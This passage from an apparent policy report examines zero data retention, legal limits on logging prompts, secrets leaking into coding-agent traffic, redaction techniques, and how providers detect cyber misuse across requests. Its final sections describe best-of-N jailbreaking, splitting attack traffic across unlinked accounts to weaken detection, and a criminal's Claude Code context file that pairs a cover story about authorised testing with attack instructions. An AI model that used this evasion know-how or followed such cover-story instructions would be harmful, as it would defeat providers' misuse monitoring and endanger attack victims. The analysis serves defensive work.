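OpenAI does not explain why it links data residency to logging. One plausible reason is that it does not have monitoring systems and investigators in all ten regions, so not logging prompts is the simplest way to ensure that no logs leave a region.

The customer may get less in return than it expects. OpenAI promises to store content in the region only when a function requires storage. A ZDR customer who uses only the main text endpoints stores very little, so the promise matters mostly for uploaded files and batches of requests. For the seven regions in the table's last row, OpenAI may also process content and store it temporarily outside the region. A Canadian company's prompt could therefore leave Canada, and OpenAI's investigators would still have no copy of it. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention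 Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* notes that ZDR doesn't meet every demand for local control either.

Europe is the exception, because OpenAI also accepts two arrangements there that keep content. Private Retention with Private Safety Processing (PSP) keeps encrypted logs that staff normally can't read. Safety Retention lets OpenAI keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff review it. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention on a particular customer for particular models if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". A European customer under suspicion can therefore keep its data in Europe while OpenAI gathers evidence. In Japan or Canada, OpenAI would apparently have to withdraw either the model or its commitment to keep the data in the region.

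This exception is good evidence that privacy law is not the reason logs are missing. Customers in the EU, where the GDPR applies, have more ways to combine data residency with retention than customers in Australia or India. The United Kingdom kept a very similar law after leaving the EU, yet its customers must choose ZDR or MAM. The difference seems to come from what OpenAI has built and agreed to offer.

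Some information leaves the region whichever control the customer chooses. Data residency does not apply to system data, and classifier outputs, which OpenAI counts as metadata, can probably leave too if they contain no customer content. A central team could notice that accounts in Tokyo and Toronto became active at the same hours and triggered the same kind of alert, but it could not read the prompts to find out whether the accounts were working on the same attack.

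### Who may read the traffic

Other rules restrict who may read a record, even when a company is allowed to store it. According to Anthropic, its customers work under tight rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports, and want any human reviewer to be one of their own staff, who already have the training and clearance. Anthropic had a reason to stress this problem, because it was announcing a product that lets customers' own staff do the review, but the rules are much older than the product.

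Employment law protects developers whose prompts are logged. A record of each prompt with its author and time shows what a person worked on, how quickly and with how much help. In Germany, the works council, which represents a company's staff, must agree before the employer introduces technology designed to monitor behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court ruled that a company could let staff use ChatGPT without the works council's consent, because staff used private accounts and the employer couldn't see what they typed. An employer that collected prompts to look for misuse could not rely on this reasoning, because it would have access to what staff typed.

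The European Court of Human Rights also limited workplace monitoring in its 2017 ruling in *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. A Romanian company had read an employee's messages and dismissed him for private use of his work account. The court ruled against Romania, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the employee knew in advance how far the monitoring would go. Employers may still monitor staff, but they must give notice and have a good reason. A company that plans to search its developers' sessions after a security alert should therefore tell them in advance. The user codes that an intermediary can send to a provider raise the same concern, because they can be used to follow one employee's work over time.

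Laws on the confidentiality of communications could be more restrictive, because they can forbid automatic inspection as well as storage. The EU's ePrivacy Directive prohibits anyone other than the users from intercepting or storing communications without the users' consent, with some exceptions. When the EU extended this rule to messaging services in December 2020, companies that scanned messages for child sexual abuse lost their legal basis for doing so, and the EU passed a temporary exemption in 2021 to let them continue. The exemption did not cover scanning for malware.

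A conversation with a model probably falls outside this rule, because EU law defines a messaging service as one that connects people with each other. The rule might apply to an AI assistant built into a messaging service, where the prompt could include messages from people who never chose to use the assistant. If the directive did apply, a real-time classifier would need a legal justification even under ZDR.

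Banks have their own secrecy rules. In Switzerland, bank employees and the bank's agents can go to prison for revealing client information. A bank there may worry more about a reviewer at a foreign company who can read a prompt than about an encrypted copy of it. Even ordinary coding can expose client information to such a reviewer, because a developer who uses a model to debug a payment system may include test data with real clients' details.

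European law is stricter about health data, and legitimate interests alone are not enough to process it. A hospital usually has another legal ground, such as providing care, and an AI provider acting as the hospital's processor can rely on that. But if the provider is the controller of its abuse log, it needs its own legal ground for any patient records in the log.

Under US health law, a hospital can let an AI provider handle patient records if the provider signs a contract to protect them. OpenAI states that customers with such a contract can use eligible endpoints for patient data under Private Retention and Safety Retention, even though OpenAI may keep the data. Under Safety Retention, its staff may also read flagged content. US hospitals can therefore accept some human monitoring, at least under this contract.

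Lawyers have to protect their clients' confidences, and in the United States they can lose legal privilege (the right to keep legal advice out of court) by sharing those confidences with outsiders. Since 2017, Germany has allowed lawyers and doctors to share confidential information with outside service providers, but only as far as the service requires, and the provider has to be sworn to secrecy. Running the model is clearly part of the service, but it's harder to argue that the service requires the provider's employees to read a client's file when a classifier wrongly flags it as an attack plan.

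### Laws that require records

The EU's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data-protection law, provide otherwise. These duties don't apply yet because the EU amended the act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

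Even then, the logging duty will exclude most of the traffic in which cyber misuse occurs, because an ordinary coding agent is not a high-risk system under the act. For high-risk systems, the act requires a log of events, which need not include the full text of every prompt.

The AI Act's rules on incidents are more relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic. Since August 2025, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have had to track, document and report serious incidents. These include serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which a cyberattack could cause. Under the EU's code of practice for complying with the act, companies should keep their incident documentation for at least five years. But the act does not require them to store all traffic in case an incident comes to light later. If a ZDR customer's account were used to attack a power company,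 the provider could report the account and any alerts, but perhaps not what the model contributed.

Courts can also order a company to keep data it would normally delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted its users' conversations as evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that privacy laws around the world gave users a right to deletion. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user's request or a privacy law might require deletion.

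OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused three days later. She was concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete their conversations to hide it. OpenAI (2025) replied in its formal objection in June that the publishers had no evidence of this and had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data had nothing to do with their claims. By then the court had limited the order to consumer ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI argued that the API should be exempt too, since API customers can't pick out individual logs to delete, but the court kept the API in the order. The district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place on 26 June and called the concern about deletion a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

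OpenAI says in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that Wang's order did not affect ZDR traffic, because OpenAI never stores it. The order doesn't mention ZDR, but its wording supports OpenAI's reading, since it required the company to keep data it "would otherwise" delete and not to create new records.

Under the order, OpenAI had to keep ordinary API customers' prompts past the usual 30 days, with no end date, but it had nothing to preserve for ZDR customers. Companies therefore have a reason to want ZDR even if they trust the provider and no privacy law restricts logging, because a provider can't be made to hand over a prompt it never stored. In January 2026, Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New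 York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang ordered OpenAI in March to produce 88 million output logs. The publishers had at first sought enterprise and API logs too, but the parties narrowed the search to a sample of consumer conversations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*.

The extra data did not help find cyber misuse, because OpenAI kept it in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. An investigator tracing an intrusion from three months earlier could not search it, even if it held the relevant prompts.

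The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Accounts linked to websites listed by the publishers remained under preservation regardless of location. The parties negotiated the exception for Europe, so the court never had to decide whether the order conflicted with the GDPR. This is unclear, because the GDPR's right to deletion has an exception for data needed in legal claims.

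## Credentials and proprietary code in developer traffic

Developers' prompts contain personal data, unpublished company source code and secrets. A secret is a credential that grants access to a system, such as a password, a private key or an API key (a string that a program sends to prove it may use a service). The theft of any conversation log violates the privacy of the people in it, but someone who steals a log of coding sessions may also be able to log in to a company's database.

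### How secrets get into a request

Developers often keep a program's passwords and keys in a configuration file named ".env", with one secret per line. When the program fails, some paste the whole file into the prompt. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, studied logs from a security-testing agent and found that API keys mostly arrived this way. The accompanying message was usually short, such as a request to continue from a failed run.

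A coding agent can also open the file itself. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that if Claude Code is allowed to read ".env", the contents enter the tool output, which the agent then sends to the model. A project note telling the agent not to read secrets does not enforce this, so a company that wants to prevent it has to block the read in the settings. Even then, shell commands inherit any secrets in Claude Code's environment, and a command that lists the environment prints them. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which proposes a defence for coding agents, assumes that the agent can read the keys and passwords on the machine where it works.

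Programs print secrets too. A developer may have added a line that displays a key while debugging and forgotten to remove it. A stack trace, the report a program prints when it crashes, can include a database address with the password inside it. According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), credentials printed to the terminal end up in the text the model works from, and existing secret detectors don't cover this channel. A key that a developer deleted from the code last year is also still in the repository's history, and an agent that searches the history for the origin of a bug may retrieve it.

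The developer is unlikely to notice all of this. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of sessions with Claude and Codex coding agents, found an average of more than nine requests per session and about 11 tool calls per request, or roughly 100 tool results per session. Most of these results go to the model without anyone reading them first. Agents tend to resend the conversation so far with each step, so a provider may receive the same key many times. In Mayoral-Vilches's data, one GitHub access token appeared 1,023 times in three sessions.

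### How often it happens

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy et al., 2025) searched 82,843 ChatGPT conversations that contained code and found a real secret supplied by the user in 84 of them, about one in 1,000. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and took place in a chat window, so users had to paste the secrets themselves.

Mayoral-Vilches reports a higher rate for the security-testing agent. Between March 2025 and May 2026, 1,059 of 230,935 sessions (0.46%) contained a credential in the prompt, and 1,758 contained details of live systems, such as internal hostnames and storage bucket names. The figures come from Alias Robotics, which makes the agent, collected the logs and supplies parts of the dataset to its customers. Security testers also handle more credentials than most programmers do. However, both studies searched for keys and tokens with recognisable forms,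 so they probably missed many ordinary passwords.

Even if only a small share of sessions contain a credential, a log of all sessions is still dangerous. Suppose a coding product has 50,000 developers who each run one session a day. If 0.46% of sessions contain a credential, a 30-day log would include 6,900 of them.

Harmonic Security, which sells software for controlling what staff enter into AI tools, has published broader figures. Security Boulevard's *Massive Amounts of Sensitive Data Being Shared with GenAI Tools* (2026) reports that 2.6% of the 22.4 million prompts Harmonic analyzed contained sensitive company data, and that code was the largest category, at 30% of exposures. Harmonic's earlier release on Business Wire gave a rate of 4.37% for one million prompts from April to June 2025. The samples covered different sets of tools, so the drop doesn't prove that staff became more careful.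 In a release for July to September 2025, carried by CIO Influence, proprietary source code made up about 16% of sensitive disclosures.

SC Media's *Almost a quarter of the files workers upload to AI* reports that Harmonic recorded the April–June prompts with a browser extension. A browser extension doesn't capture prompts to coding agents that run in a terminal, so these figures mostly describe office work.

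GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, looks for them in code rather than prompts. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% of all public commits, although GitGuardian cautions that developers decide what to publish. Private repositories, where companies use coding agents most, were about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets. GitGuardian also analysed data from 6,943 machines infected by the Shai-Hulud 2 malware and found 33,185 different secrets, or almost five per machine. More than half of those machines were automated build servers rather than laptops.

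*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that a vendor's count depends on what its detector covers and what it treats as a secret, and that finding a credential doesn't prove it still worked. The GitGuardian figures still show that agents work among many credentials. But none of these studies measured how many of those credentials agents send to providers in tool output, which may well be the largest route by which credentials reach providers.

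### Why a log becomes a target

Deleting a log after 30 days limits how many secrets a thief can find in it, but not how long those secrets remain useful. GitGuardian retested keys that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Most of them are "bearer" credentials, which work from any computer for anyone who has a copy. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes tying an agent's credentials to particular hardware, lists this portability as one of the main weaknesses behind recent incidents.

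Attackers have good reason to look for these logs. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), a study of the security of AI agents for penetration testing, lists stored agent logs and API keys as the two main classes of valuable target.

A breach of a prompt log would also be harder to clean up than a breach of a system built to hold secrets. In June 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that its users had stored for their hosted applications, and advised them to replace the keys. Those users could look up which keys they had stored. A company whose agents have read thousands of files doesn't know which passwords ended up in the provider's log, and the provider would have to search the log to find out.

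The provider's log may not be the only copy of a developer's session. The agent that Mayoral-Vilches studied sends its session logs to his employer, Alias Robotics, unless the user turns this off, and the company had collected 18 terabytes by May 2026. Wu and colleagues note that third-party relays could keep another copy. Mayoral-Vilches argues that a few AI providers now hold so much working information from attackers and defenders that one breach could disrupt whole countries. His concern is reasonable, although his employer has an interest in the solution he proposes. He recommends that companies run a specialised model on their own premises, and the Alias Robotics dataset is meant to help train that model.

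The risk of a breach gives customers another reason to ask for ZDR. In July 2026, Anthropic offered eligible customers control over the encryption keys for the data it kept, and a log of who had accessed that data. Encryption protects against a thief who copies the disks, but not against one who takes over the software that decrypts the text for monitoring, so a provider that wants to be safe from both also has to limit its own monitoring.

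### Removing the secrets

Redacting a conversation, or removing the sensitive items from it, could let a provider keep the rest. The provider can redact the text after its real-time classifier has judged the original and before it writes anything to the log. Or the customer can redact the text before sending the request, in which case neither the classifier nor the model receives the secret.

Redaction software usually starts by searching for patterns. Some rules match the recognisable form that many services give their keys. For example, GitHub's personal access tokens can start with "ghp_" and Anthropic's API keys with "sk-ant-". Other rules match names such as "CLIENT_SECRET" and capture whatever follows. These name-based rules catch a lot of harmless text. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues applied them to the conversations they studied, they got 1,380 hits, many of which were placeholders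 the model had written for the user to replace.

An entropy test can remove some of these. It measures how evenly a string uses its characters, with the formula H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. A random 40-character key drawn from 64 possible characters scores about 4.8 bits and the password "Summer2026!" scores 3.1, so a threshold of 4 would catch the key but miss the password. It would also miss a random key written in hexadecimal, which uses only 16 characters and scores about 3.7. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would catch that key, but it would also flag Git commit IDs, which look as random but aren't secret.

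Learned detectors combine many such clues. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 invented strings, half realistic secrets and half dummies, using 43 features of each string. It was right 99.71% of the time on invented test strings. On the real conversations, it reduced the 1,380 hits to 209, of which a manual check confirmed only 111. The researchers don't report how many real secrets it discarded. Other learned detectors recognise names and addresses. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of coding sessions, used one of these, Presidio, to remove personal data, then the scanner TruffleHog to remove credentials.

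The software then replaces each item with a placeholder, such as "API_KEY_1". The same key gets the same placeholder throughout the request, so the model can follow which key goes where. If the customer's machine keeps a table of placeholders and originals, it can also reverse the substitution. When the model writes a command containing "API_KEY_1", the machine inserts the real key just before running the command. The reversal fails if the model changes the placeholder even slightly.

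*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* recommends keeping keys out of the prompt. The agent requests an action, and a separate program that holds the key carries it out.

### What LLM-Redactor measured

Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, compared eight ways of hiding sensitive content from an AI provider.

| Technique | What leaves the customer's machine | How the researchers tested it |
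|---|---|---|
| Local model | Nothing, if a small model on the machine can answer | Full benchmark |
| Redaction | Text with placeholders | Full benchmark |
| Rephrasing | A local model's rewording without identifying details | Full benchmark, with redaction |
| Added noise | Text with a few words swapped at random | Full benchmark, with redaction |
| Secure enclave | The full text, sent to hardware that shields it from the operator | Check of the hardware's credentials, no model run |
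| Split inference | Numbers from the first layers of the model | Simulation |
| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted text that the server processes without decrypting | Simulation |
| Multi-party computation | Pieces of the text, divided among several servers | Simulation |

Only the first four are practical for most companies today. The researchers estimate that running a model on fully encrypted text takes 10,000 to 100,000 times the normal computing time.

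The benchmark has 1,300 invented prompts with 4,014 marked items. The prompts are 500 texts with personal details, 300 configuration files and snippets with secrets, 200 descriptions that identify someone without naming them, and 300 samples of company code. An item counts as fully leaked if it appears unchanged in the outgoing request, and as partly leaked if at least four consecutive characters remain. The table gives the results for the two kinds of prompt that matter most here.

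| Method | Secrets leaked in full | Secrets leaked in full or part | Code items leaked in full | Code items leaked in full or part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | 16.2% | 31.8% | 42.8% | 58.5% |
| Redaction and rephrasing | 21.4% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 55.8% |
| Redaction and noise | 24.4% | 30.3% | 42.3% | 51.7% |
| Local model | 24.2% | 24.2% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| Local model and redaction | 4.2% | 6.3% | 28.5% | 38.1% |
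| Local model, redaction and rephrasing | 3.6% | 6.4% | 12.3% | 31.3% |

Redaction alone let through about one secret in six. Patterns caught every AWS access key and bearer token but missed all the passwords, which have no fixed form. Code was even harder to redact, because internal function names look like any others. Companies that know their own formats can reduce leaks by adding patterns for them. When the researchers added a pattern for the invented company's employee numbers, the leak rate for those numbers fell from 79.8% to zero.

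The best combination worked in large part because many requests never left the machine. The local model handled 75% of the prompts with secrets and 38% of those with code. In the code requests that did go out, roughly half of the sensitive items still leaked in full or in part. The provider has no record of requests answered locally, so this method protects secrets partly by widening the coverage gap. That may not matter much for serious attacks, because the local model had only about three billion parameters and a request it can handle is probably not sophisticated.

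Redaction made the answers worse. Agyemang and colleagues had one model answer the original and redacted versions of each prompt, and a judge model pick the better answer. On 50 prompts with secrets, the judge chose the answer to the original 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The researchers call this loss of quality modest, but they measured how often the original won, not by how much. They didn't run this test on the local model's answers or on rephrased prompts.

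Speed matters more for agents than for chat. Redaction took less than 30 milliseconds per prompt, but redaction and rephrasing together took about two seconds. With both, an agent would lose around 16 seconds on a request that takes eight steps, the average in *TraceLab*.

All of these prompts came from templates, and the researchers expect real prompts to reveal further blind spots. A "redacted" log of developer traffic would probably still contain some working secrets and a good deal of recognisable code, so a company that wants ZDR because it fears a breach has little reason to accept such a log instead.

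### When the secret is the evidence

Redaction can also remove evidence an investigator needs. For example, a user of account A might ask a model to fix a script that logs in to a hospital's patient database. Three days later, a user of account B, registered under another name, might ask for help copying large tables. Both requests look like routine administration. The only link between them is a password that appears in both, which redaction could remove.

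Ordinary placeholders remove that link. LLM-Redactor discards its table after each request, so the password becomes "PASSWORD_1" on both days, as does the first password in each of everyone else's requests. If the hospital later reports the theft and gives the provider the stolen password, the provider can't find it by searching the log.

A keyed token would preserve the link. The provider feeds the password and its own secret key, K, into a keyed hash function such as HMAC, then stores the output in place of the password. The same password and key always produce the same output, and nobody can calculate the password from that output.

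| Day | Account | Secret in the request | Ordinary placeholder | Keyed token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | Hospital's database password | PASSWORD_1 | PASSWORD_7f3a |
| Thursday | B | Hospital's database password | PASSWORD_1 | PASSWORD_7f3a |
| Friday | C | A different password | PASSWORD_1 | PASSWORD_c29e |

An investigator can now connect A and B without learning the password. When the hospital reports the theft, the provider can compute the token for the reported password and search for that token. *TraceLab* does something similar in its published data, which omits the text of messages and tool results but gives each user, project and session a fixed pseudonym. This lets other researchers follow one user across sessions without reading anything the user wrote.

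The key, K, matters because people choose guessable passwords. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters, and a machine that computes ten billion ordinary hashes per second could try them all in 21 seconds. A thief needs both the log and K to check guesses, so K has to stay in a separate system. Real tokens also need to be longer than the ones in the table. With 64-bit tokens, the chance that any two of 100,000 different secrets share a token is less than one in a billion.

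The method has other limits:

- The software can only replace secrets that it detects. A missed password stays in the log in readable form and gets no token.
- The match has to be exact. The same password with a stray space, or encoded as part of a web address, produces a completely different token unless the software first converts both to a standard form.
- A and B get matching tokens only if the same K covers both accounts. If every customer holds its own key, as a cautious bank might demand, the provider can't link activity across customers. If the provider changes K every month to limit the damage from a theft, it can't link activity across months.
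- An attacker who uses a new credential in every session leaves nothing to match.

Repeated appearances of a secret are also weak evidence of theft. The 84 conversations with secrets in *WildCode Revisited* contained only 34 different keys, because some users sent the same prompt repeatedly. The GitHub token that appeared 1,023 times in Mayoral-Vilches's data came from a single operator. An alert should therefore count the accounts that sent a secret, not how many times it appeared. Even then, two accounts may share a secret because a company and its contractor work on the same database, or because both users copied a sample key from a tutorial.

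### Whose key and whose code?

A provider that kept the original password wouldn't necessarily know whose it was. *Agent Authenticator* observes that services can't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, and that nothing ties an action to the person who authorised it. If the service that issued a key can't tell who is using it, a model provider that only finds the key in a prompt is even less able to. The paper cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which are programs that connect AI agents to other tools and data. Of these, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard way of granting limited permissions. A fixed key is often a random string that doesn't include its owner's name.

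Some credentials contain clues about whom they belong to. A JSON web token, which many websites use to keep a user logged in, often names the website and the user, so a provider could check whether they match the customer. But in Mayoral-Vilches's data, these tokens appeared in more than half of the sessions with a credential, and most came from web traffic that testers had captured with a tool called Burp Suite. Some of the testers were working for bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The check would not distinguish a tester with permission from an intruder, because both would have tokens that name somebody else's website.

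The provider could test the key, but then it would be using someone's credential without permission. Even if the key worked, that wouldn't prove theft or ownership. The service that issued the key could identify the account it belongs to, but couldn't determine whether the account's owner had agreed to this use.

A customer's security team is better placed, since it can check whether a key belongs to the company. This is a good reason to send such alerts to the customer, as Anthropic plans to do under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but it doesn't help if the customer is the intruder. An attacker may also be using the customer's account, since Anthropic has found cases of attackers misusing enterprise customers' credentials. Alerts would become more reliable if companies kept their own keys out of prompts, because any key that did appear would then be more likely to belong to someone else.

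When a developer asks a model to find flaws in proprietary code, the provider may also be unable to tell whether the developer is authorised to test it. The provider can recognise a well-known open-source project, but it has nothing to compare a private repository with. The code could belong to the developer's employer, to a client that has hired the developer to test it, or to a company it was stolen from. If a consultancy's account submits code with a bank's copyright notice, the notice doesn't show that the code was stolen, because banks hire consultancies.

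Redaction often removes the best clues to whether a developer is entitled to use the code. Email addresses in the commit history could show that the developer works for the company that owns it, but they are personal data. LLM-Redactor's benchmark also includes project codenames, internal function names and database layouts among the items to hide. A company that redacts thoroughly therefore sends code that could belong to anyone, and a thief can redact stolen code with the same software.

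## Which cyber misuse cannot be seen without stored traffic

One request may not show whether a developer is entitled to the code or password in it, but the same person's other requests might. A request to sort a list of customer records is much more suspicious if the same account was used the night before to guess passwords for that company's servers. Cross-request detection means finding misuse by analysing many requests together, across time, sessions or accounts. It needs a record of the earlier requests, though not always their text. Sometimes one number per request is enough. Even the full text from one account can be too little if the rest of the attack ran elsewhere.

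### How widely the evidence is spread

Some requests are plainly harmful on their own, so a real-time classifier can block them even under zero data retention (ZDR). *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) says that Anthropic blocks ransomware development and mass data theft this way on its most capable models.

A long session can turn harmful gradually. A user may start with a question about their own login page and end up, 80 steps later, on someone else's server. The provider may not need to store the early steps to notice this, because agents usually resend the earlier conversation, so a classifier that reads the whole of step 80 also reads most of what came before. This is an inference from how agents work, and it fails when the agent shortens the old conversation to save space or hands part of the job to a sub-agent, which is another instance of the model with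 its own, narrower prompt.

Other misuse shows up only across many sessions of one account. One example, from Anthropic, is "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. The version that works gets past the safeguards, so most of the evidence is in the failed attempts. A provider could catch simple cases by counting blocked requests per account. A more patient attacker changes the approach instead of the wording. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-language operators who asked for step-by-step coding help with malware after their direct requests had failed. The smaller requests needn't resemble the blocked ones, so the count could stop rising when the attacker begins to succeed.

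Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports a harder example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or about what security tools can detect. A system administrator could easily ask both in the same week, but the pair becomes worrying if both questions concern the same company and the user doesn't work there. The stored labels "vulnerability research" and "remote access" would not show that. The provider needs the text, or a derived signal that identifies the target, such as a keyed token for the company's name.

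Anthropic also lists state-sponsored espionage and data extortion among the patterns that its classifiers can find only by looking across many requests. Extortion is probably easier to spot, because an extortionist has to threaten the victim at some point, and a ransom note is incriminating on its own. A spy doesn't have to threaten anyone, and may need the model's help only with a long series of network administration tasks.

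An attacker can also divide the work among several accounts. UNC5673, a group linked to China, used a tool that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). If such a tool sends each request through whichever account has capacity left, the full logs of any one account, or even any one provider, would cover only part of the campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work.

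Finally, the decisive evidence may come from outside the AI providers. OpenAI (2025) banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with known hacking groups, and the email address used to register at least one of them had reportedly also sent phishing messages. A registration address is account data, which the provider keeps even under ZDR, so it could make the same match without stored prompts, but it could not then look up what the account had been doing. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes malware developers whose own posts in a Telegram channel revealed apparent ties to Russian-speaking criminal groups.

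### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives every request a suspicion score. Scores are normally distributed with variance 1, and the mean is 0 for benign requests and 0.5 for malicious ones, so 31% of malicious requests score below the benign average. Each user makes 30 requests, either all benign or all malicious, with independent scores. The provider can flag at most 1% of benign users. These numbers are invented, so only the comparison between methods matters.

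The provider could judge each request alone and flag a user if any score exceeds a threshold, t. A benign user avoids a flag only if all 30 scores stay below t, so flagging just 1% of benign users requires Φ(t)³⁰ = 0.99, where Φ(t) is the share of benign scores below t. This gives t ≈ 3.40. A malicious request has a 0.186% chance of exceeding 3.40, and the chance that at least one of 30 does is 1 − 0.99814³⁰, or about 5%.

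If the provider keeps the scores, it can add them up. A benign user's total has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.48. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above that mean, at about 12.74, flags only 1% of benign users. A malicious user's total has the same spread but a mean of 30 × 0.5 = 15, so it exceeds the threshold about 66% of the time. Adding works because the gap between the two means grows in proportion to the number of requests, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

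A more cautious provider might keep one bit per request, recording whether the score was above 0. Half of benign requests and 69% of malicious ones score above 0. If the provider flags users with at least 22 such requests out of 30, the binomial distribution gives a 0.8% chance of flagging a benign user and about a 39% chance of flagging a malicious one. With a threshold of 21, the provider would flag 2.1% of benign users and break the rule. In practice, providers are more likely to record only requests that look quite suspicious. If the bit records whether the score was above 2, the provider can flag users with four or more such requests, and it catches about 14% of malicious users.

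If the attacker splits the 30 requests evenly among three accounts that the provider can't link, the provider can still add up the scores within each account. But to keep the overall false alarm rate at 1%, it must limit the rate for each account to about 0.33%, which puts the threshold for ten requests at about 8.58. A malicious account's total score has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3.16, so it exceeds the threshold about 13% of the time. The chance that at least one of the three accounts exceeds it is 1 − 0.87³, or about 34%. Even then, the provider has usually found only one account, and the attacker can keep using the other two.

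| What the provider keeps | When it flags a user | Malicious users caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing after each request | Any score above 3.40 | 5% |
| One bit per request, for scores above 2 | 4 or more marks | 14% |
| One bit per request, for scores above 0 | 22 or more marks | 39% |
| Scores, with all requests in one account | Total above 12.74 | 66% |
| Scores, with requests split among three unlinked accounts | Any account's total above 8.58 | 34% |

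When 30 accounts send one request each, adding up each account's scores is the same as judging each request alone, so the rate falls back to 5%. Linking requests therefore matters as much as storing scores.

None of these methods requires the provider to store prompts. A running total for each account is a derived signal, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's ZDR terms leave room for storing classifier results. The provider may therefore still be able to detect misuse across a ZDR customer's requests. But it can only use the scores it computed at the time, because it can't run a better classifier later on prompts it didn't keep.

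It also can't easily separate real alerts from false ones. Suppose 100 users in a million are malicious. The summing method catches 66 of them and also flags about 10,000 benign users. A high total doesn't distinguish the two groups, because every flagged user has one. A person or another automated system has to look at what the users were doing.

Assuming independence also overstates how well the summing method works. Every request from a penetration tester may look somewhat suspicious, so benign scores from one user tend to rise together. If any two of a user's scores have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the total increases from 30 to 30 + 30 × 29 × 0.1 = 117. The provider then has to raise its threshold to about 25.2, and the method catches only 17% of malicious users. A provider could recover some of the lost detection by comparing each user with others in the same line of work,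 which is another reason to know who its customers are.

### Two campaigns from 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortion campaign by a criminal the company calls GTG-2002, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group". The criminal used Claude Code to break into networks, steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and the criminal demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

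Anthropic doesn't directly explain how it found GTG-2002, but later in the same document it says that it identified a Chinese group through "ad hoc threat hunting", as it had "the first case". GTG-2002 is the first case in the document, so analysts probably found it by searching records rather than following an automatic alert. They then learned what kinds of data the criminal had stolen, how Claude had sorted it and what the ransom notes contained. Most of this must have come from the content of the sessions.

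With ZDR, Anthropic could have searched text only from flagged sessions. After the case, it began building a classifier for this specific kind of activity, which suggests that its existing classifiers had not detected it reliably. Classifier scores and account records could still have raised suspicion, but Anthropic could not have identified the victims from them.

The criminal kept standing instructions in a file that Claude Code reads as context for every interaction. The file combined a cover story about authorised security testing with attack methods and rules for choosing targets. A classifier trained to recognise such files could, in principle, have spotted the campaign from one request, even if the provider stored no traffic.

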